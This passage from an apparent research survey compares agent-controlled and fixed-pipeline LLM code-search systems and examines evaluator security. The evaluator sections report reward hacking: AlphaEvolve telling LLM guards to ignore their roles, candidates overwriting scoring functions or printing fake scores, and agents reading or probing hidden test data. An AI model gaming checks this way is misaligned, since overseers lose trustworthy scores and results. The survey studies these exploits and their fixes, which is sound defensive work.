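A designer could also leave all of this to the search agent. Ai and colleagues compared the normal version of EvoTrias with one in which the agent that writes each candidate also chooses the parent, which lessons to save and when to change direction. Both versions used the same model, evaluator and number of attempts.

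Over three runs each, the normal version averaged 2.6340 on circle packing, and the version in which the agent made these decisions averaged 2.6253. On a signal-filtering task, the averages were 0.760 and 0.639. The agent that managed its own search also re-read a growing history, and its token use per attempt rose by 70 to 86% over a run, compared with 13 to 20% in the normal version. These results support the case for outside structure, but the agent had neither AgentDiscover's restarts nor its searchable database, which are meant to reduce this token use. The experiment also changed three decisions at once, so it can't show which of them code handled better.

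When code takes over such a decision, people can read the rule before the run starts, but a second model can also misjudge, so someone has to check its decisions. Zhang and colleagues describe an AEvo run on a visual reasoning puzzle in which the second agent revised the search procedure six times. The fourth revision dropped outdated feedback, sampled more varied answers and led to a stronger candidate, but the last two made the results worse. Bad revisions waste attempts, though they don't erase earlier progress because the archive keeps the best candidate.

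The second agent also needs guidance. In AEvo, it normally has written instructions on how to inspect a search and when to intervene. Without them, three runs on Anthropic's kernel task ended after 37, 65 and 99 rounds. The best result was 1,407 cycles, much worse than the complete system's 1,138 (fewer is better). People therefore still shape the search through the instructions they give this agent.

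EvoTrias checks advice by trying it and recording the effect on the score. After a stall, a separate agent suggests several new directions. Each direction gets at most two attempts, which start from the best program so far. Code records how the score changed, and the next request for suggestions includes that record.

Ai and colleagues trace this process through a run on the problem of placing 14 points in space so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest. The adviser made nine suggestions in three rounds, and three of them led to a new best score. The first was to solve the problem with exact constraints instead of the smooth approximation that earlier programs had kept refining. The first attempt at this scored 0.9452, well below the existing best of 0.9931, but the second reached 0.9994. A stricter rule that allowed only one attempt per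 suggestion would have rejected the idea.

Recording scores this way works when one or two attempts can test a suggestion. AgentDiscover's second agent, the adviser, gives general advice that can influence dozens of candidates, so no single score can show whether the advice was good. Paired forks can, but they require extra runs. In an ordinary run, the adviser itself reviews how the search went under its earlier advice and decides what to change.

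## Running the evaluator: who can call it, read it and change it

Restarts, reminders and outside advice all depend on the score, so an error in the score can make any of them go wrong. Control over scoring consists of four separate powers: writing the evaluator, calling it, reading its code or test data, and changing it or the result it returns. Agent systems let the agent call the evaluator, and their designers mostly try to withhold the other three powers.

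| System | Who writes the evaluator | Who calls it | Who can read its code and data | Who can alter it or its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People | Fixed code; in many mathematical tasks, candidates can also call the scoring function as they run | People; the model reads only what they put in the prompt | People |
| AVO | People | The agent | Not specified | Not specified |
| CORAL | People | The agent | People | People |
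| AgentDiscover | People | The agent, through a server | People | People |

This is the division the designers intended. Some candidates got round it, in fixed pipelines as well as in agent systems.

AlphaEvolve's model can't run the evaluator or open its files, but many of its candidates are search programs that call the scoring function themselves.

In CORAL, the agent asks for a score with one command. CORAL's code then saves the agent's changes, loads the evaluator from a private folder, runs it in a separate process with a time limit (five minutes by default) and records the result. The agent receives the score and written feedback. Qu and colleagues say the agent can't inspect or modify the scoring code, and they claim only that this reduces opportunities for reward hacking.

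AgentDiscover puts the agent and the evaluator in separate containers, which are sealed-off environments on the same machine. The server runs its copy of each submitted program without network access. It fetches the hidden test data before any candidate exists and stores it where no agent can see it. The agent can write to the database only through a few fixed tools, so it can't enter a score of its own. The ban on looking up published results is weaker because it is partly just an instruction. Farahbakhsh and colleagues remove the web tools by default, but the agent's container still needs a network connection to reach its language model.

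Chen and colleagues don't describe comparable isolation for AVO or say whether the agent can read or edit the scoring code. There is no sign that AVO's kernels exploited the evaluator, and they also did well on most of the tested configurations that didn't count toward the official score. However, if those later tests used the same correctness check as the search, they would have missed any errors the search missed.

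### Exploits without an agent

A search can exploit its evaluator even when the model has no tools. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, where the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions.

It happened on the first problem the researchers tried. AlphaEvolve had to find a function for which a certain integral, the area under a curve, was as large as possible relative to the function's overall size. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, which means calculating them from the function's values at a limited number of points. Between those points a function can do almost anything. In every run, the search eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited this and received an impossibly high score. (Mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411.)

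This can happen without the model understanding the evaluator. If some candidates benefit from a numerical error, the selection rule picks them more often, and their descendants benefit from it more. To fix this, the researchers propose allowing only step functions, which are constant over each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The integrals then become sums, so the evaluator can't miss anything between the sample points. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the published bounds.

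Rounding can cause similar trouble. On another problem, the score depended on the last point at which a function changes sign. The researchers tried a fast evaluator they call "leaky", which used ordinary computer arithmetic, and a slower one that used exact fractions. The fast one allows many more attempts, but a record that only it has checked may be false. AlphaEvolve's staged evaluation can combine the two by running the slow check only on promising candidates.

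The same researchers also let candidates question a cheap language model, which made that model part of the evaluator. In one game, a candidate had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Early candidates sent sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wording that made the model repeat the formula, and the best programs did this as quickly as possible. The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model's answers were often wrong, especially for complicated functions.

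In a logic puzzle from the same paper, a program had to find the best of three prizes by questioning three guards, some of whom might lie. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should always have won $110, but it averaged only $83 because the questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's model then wrote that it would attack "the framework of the simulation itself" and wrote questions that told the guards to ignore their roles. The last of these earned the full $110 every time.

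The puzzle shows that a model in a fixed pipeline can exploit an evaluator deliberately. The model received earlier programs and their scores, identified the evaluator's weakness, and wrote its plan in its reply. The fixed order of steps limited it to one attempt per call, but the archive preserved the idea for later calls.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Let the Barbarians In*, which tested three open-source fixed pipelines on ten computer-systems tasks, such as scheduling cloud jobs and managing network traffic. They advise users to restrict which code the model may edit, to prevent reward hacking. They also found that a precise prompt, with the correctness rules spelled out, was crucial to preventing it. This suggests that some exploits occur because the prompt hasn't made clear that a shortcut breaks the rules.

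### What changes when an agent calls the evaluator

An agent can submit a candidate just to learn about the evaluator. Suppose a candidate scores badly but its error message reveals something about the hidden tests. In a fixed pipeline, the selection rule will probably never pick that candidate, so the information is usually lost. An agent can remember the information regardless of the score and design the next candidate around it.

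Agents also work with files and a command line, which gives them more ways to reach the scoring code. In Vesper, the starting folder contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and each agent can use any file in its workspace. Ishibashi and colleagues note that exploits are a particular risk when an agent can read and change the evaluation code. In the benchmark *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents tried to alter the scoring in about half of ordinary episodes, and locking the evaluator stopped these attempts.

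Hiding the evaluator makes it harder for an agent to test its work properly. Qu and colleagues found that CORAL's agents ran far fewer local tests on tasks with hidden or unrepeatable evaluations. On PRISM, a task about placing AI models on graphics chips, the evaluator generates random tests, and the agents never tested locally. Designers can reduce this problem by giving the agent sample tests of the same kind and hiding only the tests used for scoring.

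Better models may make the problem worse. Ishibashi and colleagues compared two models from the same family and found that the more capable and expensive one produced evaluator exploits at a higher rate. They tested only one task, circle packing, but a model that is better at finding unusual solutions would plausibly also be better at finding loopholes.

### The signal-processing case

In the signal-processing task, a program filters noise from a signal, and it scores higher when its output follows the true signal closely, is smooth and rarely changes direction. The evaluator that Farahbakhsh and colleagues inherited never checked the output's length.

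AgentDiscover's search found a candidate that scored 0.9259 without filtering the signal. The candidate returned only two samples, which form a straight line, so its output had no changes of direction. Its correlation with the true signal was nearly perfect, but this means little because any two pairs of differing numbers have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues added a length check and ran all five methods again:

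| Method | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

Only AgentDiscover's original score is known to come from the two-sample exploit. The other four original scores are Qu and colleagues' published averages over four runs, and nothing indicates that the programs behind them returned outputs of the wrong length. The corrected scores come from new searches, not from rescoring the old programs, so they also reflect chance variation in a single run. This probably explains why OpenEvolve's score rose, since a stricter check can't by itself improve a program.

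AgentDiscover still came first after the correction, but its lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. With one run per method, a gap that small doesn't establish that AgentDiscover is better on this task.

The length check also left a deeper problem unsolved. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave the evaluator the exact true signal, with no noise, the signal scored only 0.727 because the evaluator penalises rises and falls, even real ones. An output that smooths away some of these real movements can therefore score higher than a perfect answer.

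All five corrected scores are above 0.727, the score of the true signal, though OpenEvolve and EvoX exceed it by less than 0.002. A higher score therefore no longer shows that a program recovers the signal better. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula to make their results comparable with earlier work. The same problem may affect Ai and colleagues' experiment on who should manage the search. If they used this formula, the better version's average of 0.760 on signal filtering is also above the true signal's score.

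### Incomplete validation

The missing length check is an example of incomplete validation, where an evaluator scores an output without first checking that it is a valid answer. Qu and colleagues found several such errors in the public evaluators for their systems tasks and corrected them before their experiments.

| Task | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Placing AI models on graphics chips (PRISM) | The evaluator skipped tests on which the program crashed or ran out of time | Count each failure as an extremely bad result |
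| Ordering database transactions | Invalid schedules received positive scores | Give them zero |
| Balancing a model's load between chips (EPLB) | The evaluator ignored parts of the model that the program had failed to place | Count the missing part's entire load against a single slot |
| Reordering a table (LLM-SQL) | Columns with mixed types of data caused crashes | Convert every value to text |

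With the first error, a program that handles the easy tests and crashes on the hard ones gets a better average than one that handles all of them reasonably well.

The second error could be just as damaging. A schedule's score is 1,000,000 divided by one more than its total running time. CORAL's best schedules scored 4,566, for a total time of about 218. Some transactions have to run in a particular order because they use the same data. A schedule that ignored that order and finished in 100 would have scored about 9,901, more than double the best valid result.

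The crashes on mixed data could lead a search to reject a good idea for a reason unrelated to its quality, but they don't give an invalid program a higher score.

Cheng and colleagues argue that computer systems suit this kind of search because correctness is usually easy to check. One of their examples is checking that a load balancer has scheduled every task it received. The EPLB evaluator lacked a very similar check. Such a check is easy to write, but programmers who would never leave out part of the model themselves may not think to test for it.

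One round of corrections can also miss flaws. In LLM-SQL, a program reorders the rows and columns of a table before a language model reads it. The model can reuse earlier work when a row starts with the same text as the row before it, so a good order saves time. Cheng and colleagues specify that a program may reorder the data but not change it. Qu and colleagues' correction deals only with data types. Farahbakhsh and colleagues later found that their version of the evaluator never compared the output with the original table. A candidate could therefore discard the table and return one long row repeatedly. This scored 0.994, because every row after the first matched the previous one completely, while the best legitimate program scored 0.737.

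The general fix is to check an output's shape, contents, completeness and resource use against the original task data before calculating any score. If an output fails, the evaluator should give it the worst score instead of skipping the test. The AlphaEvolve researchers did this in a geometry problem where rounding errors could hide that three points lay on a line. They gave a score of negative infinity to any arrangement with points too close together or with three points nearly in line. This may reject a few valid arrangements, but it prevents the search from building on doubtful ones.

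### Scoring within the candidate's reach

Even a complete set of checks doesn't protect the score if the candidate can change the result. If the evaluator runs the candidate in the same process that calculates the score, the candidate's code can replace parts of the scoring code, read its internal data, or print a false result that appears to come from the evaluator.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in the evaluators for four tasks. On signal processing, one candidate replaced the function that measures correlation and received a score of 200 million. Another printed a score of one billion, and the evaluator reported it as genuine. Scores this large are easy to spot, but a candidate that used the same method to add 1% to its score would be much harder to notice and could be credited with a new record.

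Hiding the scoring code doesn't stop a candidate from setting its own score. CORAL's evaluator is in a private folder, but the sample evaluator that Qu and colleagues provide for new tasks runs the candidate and uses the number the candidate prints as its score. That is fine for a short demonstration of the interface, but in a real task the candidate could print any score without seeing the private folder. Their evaluator for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is safer because the candidate supplies a function, and the evaluator checks that it satisfies the constraints and calculates the score itself.

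To repair this weakness, Farahbakhsh and colleagues run the candidate in its own process and accept only its proposed solution, such as a list of coordinates or a table. A second process, which never runs the candidate's code, scores the solution. Some file formats can carry instructions that run when another program opens the file, so AgentDiscover's repaired evaluators accept only the expected types of data.

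This separation works best when the solution is data, such as a list of numbers. A graphics kernel is a program, so the evaluator has to run it to measure its speed. The evaluator can still keep the timing and the correctness checks outside the candidate's control.

### Leaked test data

Some tasks require part of the data to stay hidden. In EPLB, a program decides how to spread parts of a model across chips, and the evaluator scores that decision on the next recorded workload. If the program could see this workload in advance, it would not have to predict anything.

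AgentDiscover's agent found two ways to get the data. Its own container blocked access to the file, but its candidates ran elsewhere and could read it. Candidates that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tried rejecting programs that contained certain keywords, but this didn't work because a program can assemble a file's location without containing it in full.

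The agent also used the evaluator's feedback to learn the test inputs. The server returned whatever a candidate printed, and every evaluation used the same workloads in the same order. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later ones contained answers prepared for exactly those inputs. In the strongest run, this raised the overall score from 0.153, the best result without cheating, to 0.201.

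The second method depends on the agent carrying information from one submission to the next. The candidate that prints its inputs doesn't need a good score, because it only collects data for a later program. A fixed pipeline that puts printed output into later prompts, as AlphaEvolve can, could leak data in the same way. But the selection rule would have to choose that candidate again, and a model would have to use the output in a single reply.

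Farahbakhsh and colleagues now give candidates only the public inputs and replace the private data with an empty folder. They also withhold printed output and error messages from the agent. This makes legitimate work harder, because the agent can no longer see why its program failed on a hidden test. It has to reproduce the failure with its own tests, which may not include the case that caused it.

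Even then, every score reveals a little about the hidden tests. If an agent submits 100 programs and keeps the best, it may keep one that happens to suit those tests. The usual solution is to score the final program on data not used in the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did this for past AtCoder contests, developing programs on public cases and then scoring them on the official tests. In one contest, AgentDiscover and CORAL scored nearly the same on the public cases, but CORAL scored slightly better on the official ones.

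Cheng and colleagues used a similar approach for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that can disappear at any time. The search received feedback from only 30% of the machine availability records, while the final score covered all of them. Searches that tested programs on just one availability pattern produced programs that performed worse.

### Vesper's second agent

Vesper's second agent looks for exploits by reading each candidate's code after scoring. If it decides that a candidate is an exploit, that candidate can't become a parent.

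The check matters because one inflated score can misdirect a whole search. FunSearch's formula, for example, would pick a program with a score of 200 million almost every time it drew from the program's island. CORAL would also be vulnerable, because after a stall its agent restarts from the highest-scoring attempt, which could be the exploit.

In Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing experiment, however, the check did not improve the best result. The stronger model's best total was the same with and without the check, except that it was 0.0049 lower when the check was on and the agent could also read the archive. The experiment had too few runs to show whether the check did harm. The rules of circle packing are easy to enforce in code, so the check may help more on tasks where the evaluator can't cover every requirement.

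A reviewer that reads code can catch problems that a barrier can't. It could notice that a program returns two samples instead of a whole signal, even if nobody wrote a rule about length. But the reviewer is also a language model and can make mistakes. In AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle, the search found ways to manipulate the models that played the guards, and comments in a candidate's code might influence a reviewer in a similar way. This would be harder with Vesper's check, because a decision to keep or reject a program gives the search much less feedback than an average that rises from $83 to $110.

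### What isolation can guarantee

If the barrier works, isolation guarantees that the intended code produced the score from the intended data, and that neither the agent nor the candidate changed the result. It also keeps the test data secret, except for what the scores reveal. These guarantees matter more as agents become more capable, because they don't depend on the agent following instructions.

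Isolating the evaluator doesn't ensure that its score measures the right thing. AgentDiscover had already separated the evaluator from its agent when the two-sample program scored 0.9259. The program only had to return an output that the evaluator accepted, so it didn't need to read or change any scoring code. The repaired evaluator is just as well protected, and it still ranks some smoothed signals above the true one.

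A program can also meet an evaluator's criteria without any exploit and still fall short of what people wanted. The AlphaEvolve researchers set a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the aim is to cover a square grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving one empty cell in every row and column. Their prompt asked for a method that works for grids of any size, but they scored programs only on grids with a perfect-square side length, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for all of those sizes, but one of the resulting programs was optimal for only some of the other sizes.

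Adding other sizes to the tests would fix this, but the search can't add them. An agent in CORAL or AgentDiscover that noticed the gap could mention it in its notes, but someone would then have to read the notes and rewrite the evaluator.

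## Whether agent control finds better solutions

Several research groups have run agents and pipelines on the same problems, and the agents usually get better scores. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the agents' control over the search, because the systems also differ in their tools, instructions and budgets.

### The case for delegation

Farahbakhsh and colleagues base their case for agents on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. A selection rule written before the run is built on human knowledge, and it assumes that the designer understands the problem better than the model will. The model's training data also covers MAP-Elites and tree search, so the model could use either one where it fits. If no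 fixed strategy suits every problem, and a stronger model improves the search as well as the candidates, then agents should gain more than pipelines as models improve.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Position* about AI systems that keep adapting after release. They expect gains from fixed heuristics to level off, but expect a capable agent to keep finding improvements as it gets more computing power.

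But Sutton's lesson doesn't clearly favour agents. AVO's supervisor, CORAL's reminders and AgentDiscover's database are human designs too, and drawing thousands of samples and keeping the best is also a general method that exploits computing power. The lesson describes a trend, so a comparison with one model and one budget can't test it. A test would have to measure whether the agents' lead grows with better models or bigger budgets.

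### What each comparison held equal

| Comparison | Model | Money | Time | Official evaluations | Runs per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVO and three pipelines, on kernels | Not stated | Not stated | Equal | Not stated | Not stated |
| CORAL and three pipelines, on 11 tasks | Same | Not reported | CORAL had no more than the shortest pipeline run | Different | 4 |
| AgentDiscover and the same systems, on the same 11 tasks | Same | Not matched | Not matched | At most 100 for AgentDiscover | 1, mostly against averages of 4 |
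| AgentDiscover, CORAL and pipelines, on contests and the kernel task | Same | Equal | Not matched | Not matched | 1 |

### AVO at equal time

Chen and colleagues compared AVO with three pipelines on three attention kernels. The pipelines were K-Search, a framework for writing graphics kernels, and two general ones, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. They gave AVO as much time as the slowest pipeline, K-Search, which averaged 11.22 hours per task. K-Search also produced the best kernels of the three pipelines, and AVO beat it by 33.0%, 38.6% and 22.0%.

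Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the agent is the source of the gains, but they leave out details needed to support this conclusion. They don't say which model the pipelines used (AVO used Claude Opus 4.6), whether the pipelines received AVO's reference documents, or how much each search cost. If the pipelines ran on a weaker model, that alone might explain the gap.

The documents are probably less important. In the ablations on grouped-query attention, AVO's kernel was only 2% slower without the documents but 88% slower without self-supervision. AVO led K-Search by 33% on the same task, so an agent with full control but no supervisor might well have done worse than K-Search.

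### CORAL at equal time and with the same model

Qu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. CORAL, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX all used Claude Opus 4.6, the same starting programs and the same evaluators. Each pipeline had three hours or 100 iterations, whichever was longer. A single CORAL agent had the best average score over four runs on nine of the 11 tasks and tied for best on the other two.

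Some of CORAL's leads were large, such as 4,566 against the best pipeline's 3,984 in transaction scheduling. Others were small, such as 0.149 against 0.146 for balancing a model's load between chips, and it's hard to tell whether these reflect a real difference without knowing how much scores varied between runs. CORAL's narrow lead on signal processing was also scored by the evaluator that failed to check the output's length.

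Qu and colleagues also emphasise that CORAL typically reached its best score within 5 to 20 official evaluations, while the pipelines took 60 to 100. This count leaves out local tests, which favours CORAL because its agents can discard most candidates before submitting any, while a pipeline has to submit every one. In circle packing, where the agents tested every candidate locally before submitting it, CORAL needed 11 evaluations and the fastest pipeline 48. In signal processing, where they tested only 7% of candidates, CORAL needed 56 and the fastest pipeline 58. Local testing doesn't explain the whole difference, since on PRISM the agents never tested locally and still needed 3 evaluations against 16. Leaving out local tests also favours CORAL in the share of evaluations that improve the best score, which was much higher for CORAL than for the pipelines.

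CORAL's results also depended on the model. With the open model MiniMax M2.5, one CORAL agent averaged 2.3531 on circle packing, and four agents working together averaged 2.5391. Both averages are below 2.5414, the score of the simple grid with a small extra circle. Qu and colleagues didn't run the pipelines with MiniMax, so we can't tell whether a fixed procedure would have helped a weaker model.

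It is difficult to test in isolation whether an agent that chooses which earlier attempts to inspect does better than a fixed retrieval rule.

### AgentDiscover at equal spending

On the same 11 tasks, again with Claude Opus 4.6, AgentDiscover led on seven and tied for best on four. On every task except signal processing, Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared one AgentDiscover run with the averages that Qu and colleagues had published. AgentDiscover's sessions could also last up to eight hours each. Many of its leads over CORAL are small, such as a cost of 618.0 against 618.4 for moving data between cloud providers, so this comparison is weak evidence of which agent is better.

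The comparisons at equal spending are more useful. AtCoder runs programming contests on problems where the best possible answer is unknown and programs compete for the highest score. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran two agents and two pipelines on five past contests. All four systems used Claude Opus 5 and had equal budgets in each contest, between $120 and $200. The table shows where the systems' programs would have placed among the original human competitors.

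| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th | 9th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC015 | 15th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AHC025 | 37th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |
| AHC041 | 10th | 31st | 1st | 1st |

Both agents outscored both pipelines in all five contests. If the four systems were equally good and the contests independent, the agents would take the top two places every time with probability $(1/6)^5$, or about 1 in 7,800, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Overfitting is also unlikely, because the final scores came from official tests that the searches hadn't used. These results are therefore the strongest evidence so far that agents can find better solutions for the same money.

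It still doesn't show that control over the search is the reason, because the agents could also run their code and generate their own test cases. Peng and colleagues' experiments with AgenticEvolve showed that this alone can help a lot.

Results were more mixed on a further set of tasks, where Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover and CORAL, run at equal spending, with the published results of TTT-Discover, the pipeline that retrains its model during the search. AgentDiscover beat TTT-Discover on all eight tasks with comparable figures. TTT-Discover beat CORAL on seven of them, although it used gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model than the GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 that CORAL used. The comparison isn't fair, because TTT-Discover had its own computing budget for training, but it does show that a pipeline can make up for a weaker model in other ways.

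### The kernel task

Anthropic's kernel exercise produced the result that is hardest to fit into a simple account of agents. All five systems used Claude Opus 5 at low reasoning effort and the same evaluator. The table gives the fewest clock cycles each system had reached at each level of spending, so lower is better.

| System | Type | $25 | $50 | $75 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | Agent | 1,016 | 976 | 973 | 960 |
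| EvoX | Pipeline | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,119 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agent | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,157 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | Pipeline | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,178 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Pipeline | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,210 | 1,187 |

EvoX, the adaptive pipeline, beat CORAL at every budget. AgentDiscover achieved a better result with $25 than any other system did with $118. At $100, it led CORAL, the other agent, by 188 cycles and the best pipeline by 138. On this task, the choice of agent system mattered more than the choice between an agent and a pipeline.

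Each result comes from a single run, and nobody has published how much results on this task vary between runs of the same system. The 50-cycle difference between EvoX and CORAL could be due to chance. AgentDiscover's lead is harder to attribute to chance, but its designers attribute its advantage over CORAL to more efficient context management, not to greater freedom.

The table also gives a rough test of whether agents benefit more from a larger budget. When the budget rose from $25 to $100, EvoX's cycle count fell by 10%, CORAL's by 9%, and OpenEvolve's and AgentDiscover's by 6% each. These results show no sign that agents gain more, although AgentDiscover started from a much lower count, where further reductions are probably harder to find.

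In Qu and colleagues' runs with the older Claude Opus 4.6, OpenEvolve's kernel took 2,740 cycles, about twice the 1,350 reached by a single CORAL agent. With Claude Opus 5 and a $100 budget, the figures were 1,174 and 1,148, a difference of about 2%. If better models favoured agents, the gap should have widened. This is weak evidence, because the two experiments had different budgets and settings, and both systems may have been approaching a limit. Still, it suggests that the size of an agent's lead over OpenEvolve in one experiment is a poor guide to its lead in the next.

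### Whether the pipelines were strong opponents

An agent's win over a pipeline means less if the pipeline is no better than a much simpler method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling puts a random selection of working programs from one round into the prompts for the next, and sometimes starts again from scratch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to put in the prompt.

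Independent sampling and sequential sampling, two simple methods, were compared with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery showed no clear benefit, though it ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

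Simple methods have limits, though. On the problem of fitting spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, both found arrangements of 438 spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. (AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger.)

Gideoni and colleagues found similar results in two other areas. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a pipeline built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. They also used search systems to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with several model calls. Scores from about 100 questions were so noisy that the searches often selected a procedure that had scored well by chance. None of the selected procedures beat asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

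How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve matched this. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

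Three of the nine problems also appear in CORAL's comparison, which allows a rough check on the pipelines that CORAL beat:

| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | Best pipeline in CORAL's comparison | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.632 | 2.6359 | 2.6320 | 2.6360 |
| Spacing 16 points in a plane (lower is better) | 12.889 | 12.889 | 12.89 | 12.89 |
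| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.38125 | 0.38089 |

Independent sampling did at least as well as the best pipeline on all three, using an older model and $20. ShinkaEvolve's results depend on the set-up. It averaged 2.6001 on circle packing for Qu and colleagues, but reached 2.63598 in all three runs for Gideoni and colleagues, who used a plainer starting program and probably searched for longer.

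On these problems, then, CORAL mostly beat weak baselines. OpenEvolve seems weak more generally, as it also came last among Gupta and colleagues' 30 harnesses. EvoX seems stronger, especially on the kernel task. But the main comparisons for AVO, CORAL and AgentDiscover all leave out repeated sampling at equal cost. Repeated sampling might do much worse on long programs such as contest entries, where a single untested reply often fails. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test a self-directed agent, so their results make the agents' wins less convincing but don't show that simple sampling would beat an agent.

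### Plain agents and imposed procedures

An agent should also be compared with a simpler one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, gave a coding agent a problem description, a starting solution and an evaluation script, and asked it to keep improving the solution. The agent could surpass earlier published results without an evolutionary framework, although the paper doesn't present it as a replacement for purpose-built systems. Agents tended to stop once their score was good enough, but a one-line prompt with a higher target reliably made them search further.

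Another possible confound is that AgentDiscover gives its agent a target and tells it to beat that target, preferably "by a clear margin". Farahbakhsh and colleagues don't say whether the pipelines' prompts named the same target. If the prompts didn't, part of AgentDiscover's lead could come from a few sentences that anyone could add to a pipeline's prompt.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports a result less favourable to long agent runs. Smith's agent had to write a program to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. It had to follow the scientific method by stating a hypothesis, predicting a score, writing the code, testing it and explaining any difference from the prediction. Its program beat a standard tool, with an average score of 0.842 against 0.803, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

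Smith then registered a plan to find out which steps had helped, and tested ten versions of the agent on a smaller benchmark, running each version ten times. All versions used the model GLM-4.7. Each run had 15 scored attempts, so Smith compared its result with the expected best result from 15 fresh sessions that shared no information.

| Version | Average best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
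| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 |
| No scientific procedure | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the test interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 fresh sessions | About 0.846 |

Seven of the ten versions did not beat fresh sessions that used the prompt without the scientific procedure. The full procedure did worse than fresh sessions and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The minimal prompt was clearly better on this benchmark, but its advantage disappeared on real genomic data that the searches hadn't used. On that data, the best programs scored 0.877 with the full procedure, 0.874 with the minimal prompt, and 0.876 with a fresh session.

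Smith concludes that automated research of this kind is mostly sampling, selection and recombination, and that relying on these was the right choice in pipelines like AlphaEvolve. The results are better evidence against imposing a procedure on an agent than against giving it freedom. The agent with the minimal prompt had the fewest instructions, and each "fresh session" was itself an agent run that used about a million tokens. The study also covers only one task and one fairly weak model. Still, it gives reason to ask of any long agent run whether many short, independent sessions would do as well for the same money.

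### What a decisive experiment would hold constant

To measure the value of control, researchers would need to separate it from the ability to run code. They could do this with five versions built on the same model:

| Version | What decides which earlier programs to build on | Can the model test while it writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing; every attempt starts fresh | No |
| Adaptive pipeline | Code | No |
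| Repeated short agent sessions | Nothing; every session starts fresh | Yes |
| Coding agent inside a pipeline | Code | Yes |
| Self-directed agent | The agent | Yes |

If the self-directed agent beat the coding agent that runs inside a pipeline, the likely reason would be its control over the search. Ai and colleagues ran the closest existing test, a small comparison of two versions of EvoTrias. The version whose agent managed its own search did worse.

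Every version would need the same reasoning effort, starting program, problem formulation, reference documents, target score and web access. The evaluator would have to reject known exploits, and the final scores should come from tests that the search never used.

Matching budgets is hard because the result can depend on whether the budget is measured in time or money. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared one AgentDiscover agent with four working in parallel, running each setup five times. The four agents found good solutions sooner, so a comparison at equal time would have favoured them, but at equal spending there was no clear difference.

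Model spending is a better basis for comparison than time or the number of official evaluations, but it omits the processor time for an agent's own experiments. On a mathematical problem, an agent can write an optimiser, run it for hours in its workspace using almost no tokens, and submit the result. A fair budget would count this processor time and all model calls, including those to supervisors and advisers. It should also include any money spent on tuning settings for the task, as Gideoni and colleagues point out. In AgentDiscover's comparisons, the pipelines and CORAL ran with default settings, while AgentDiscover's session limits varied between tasks.

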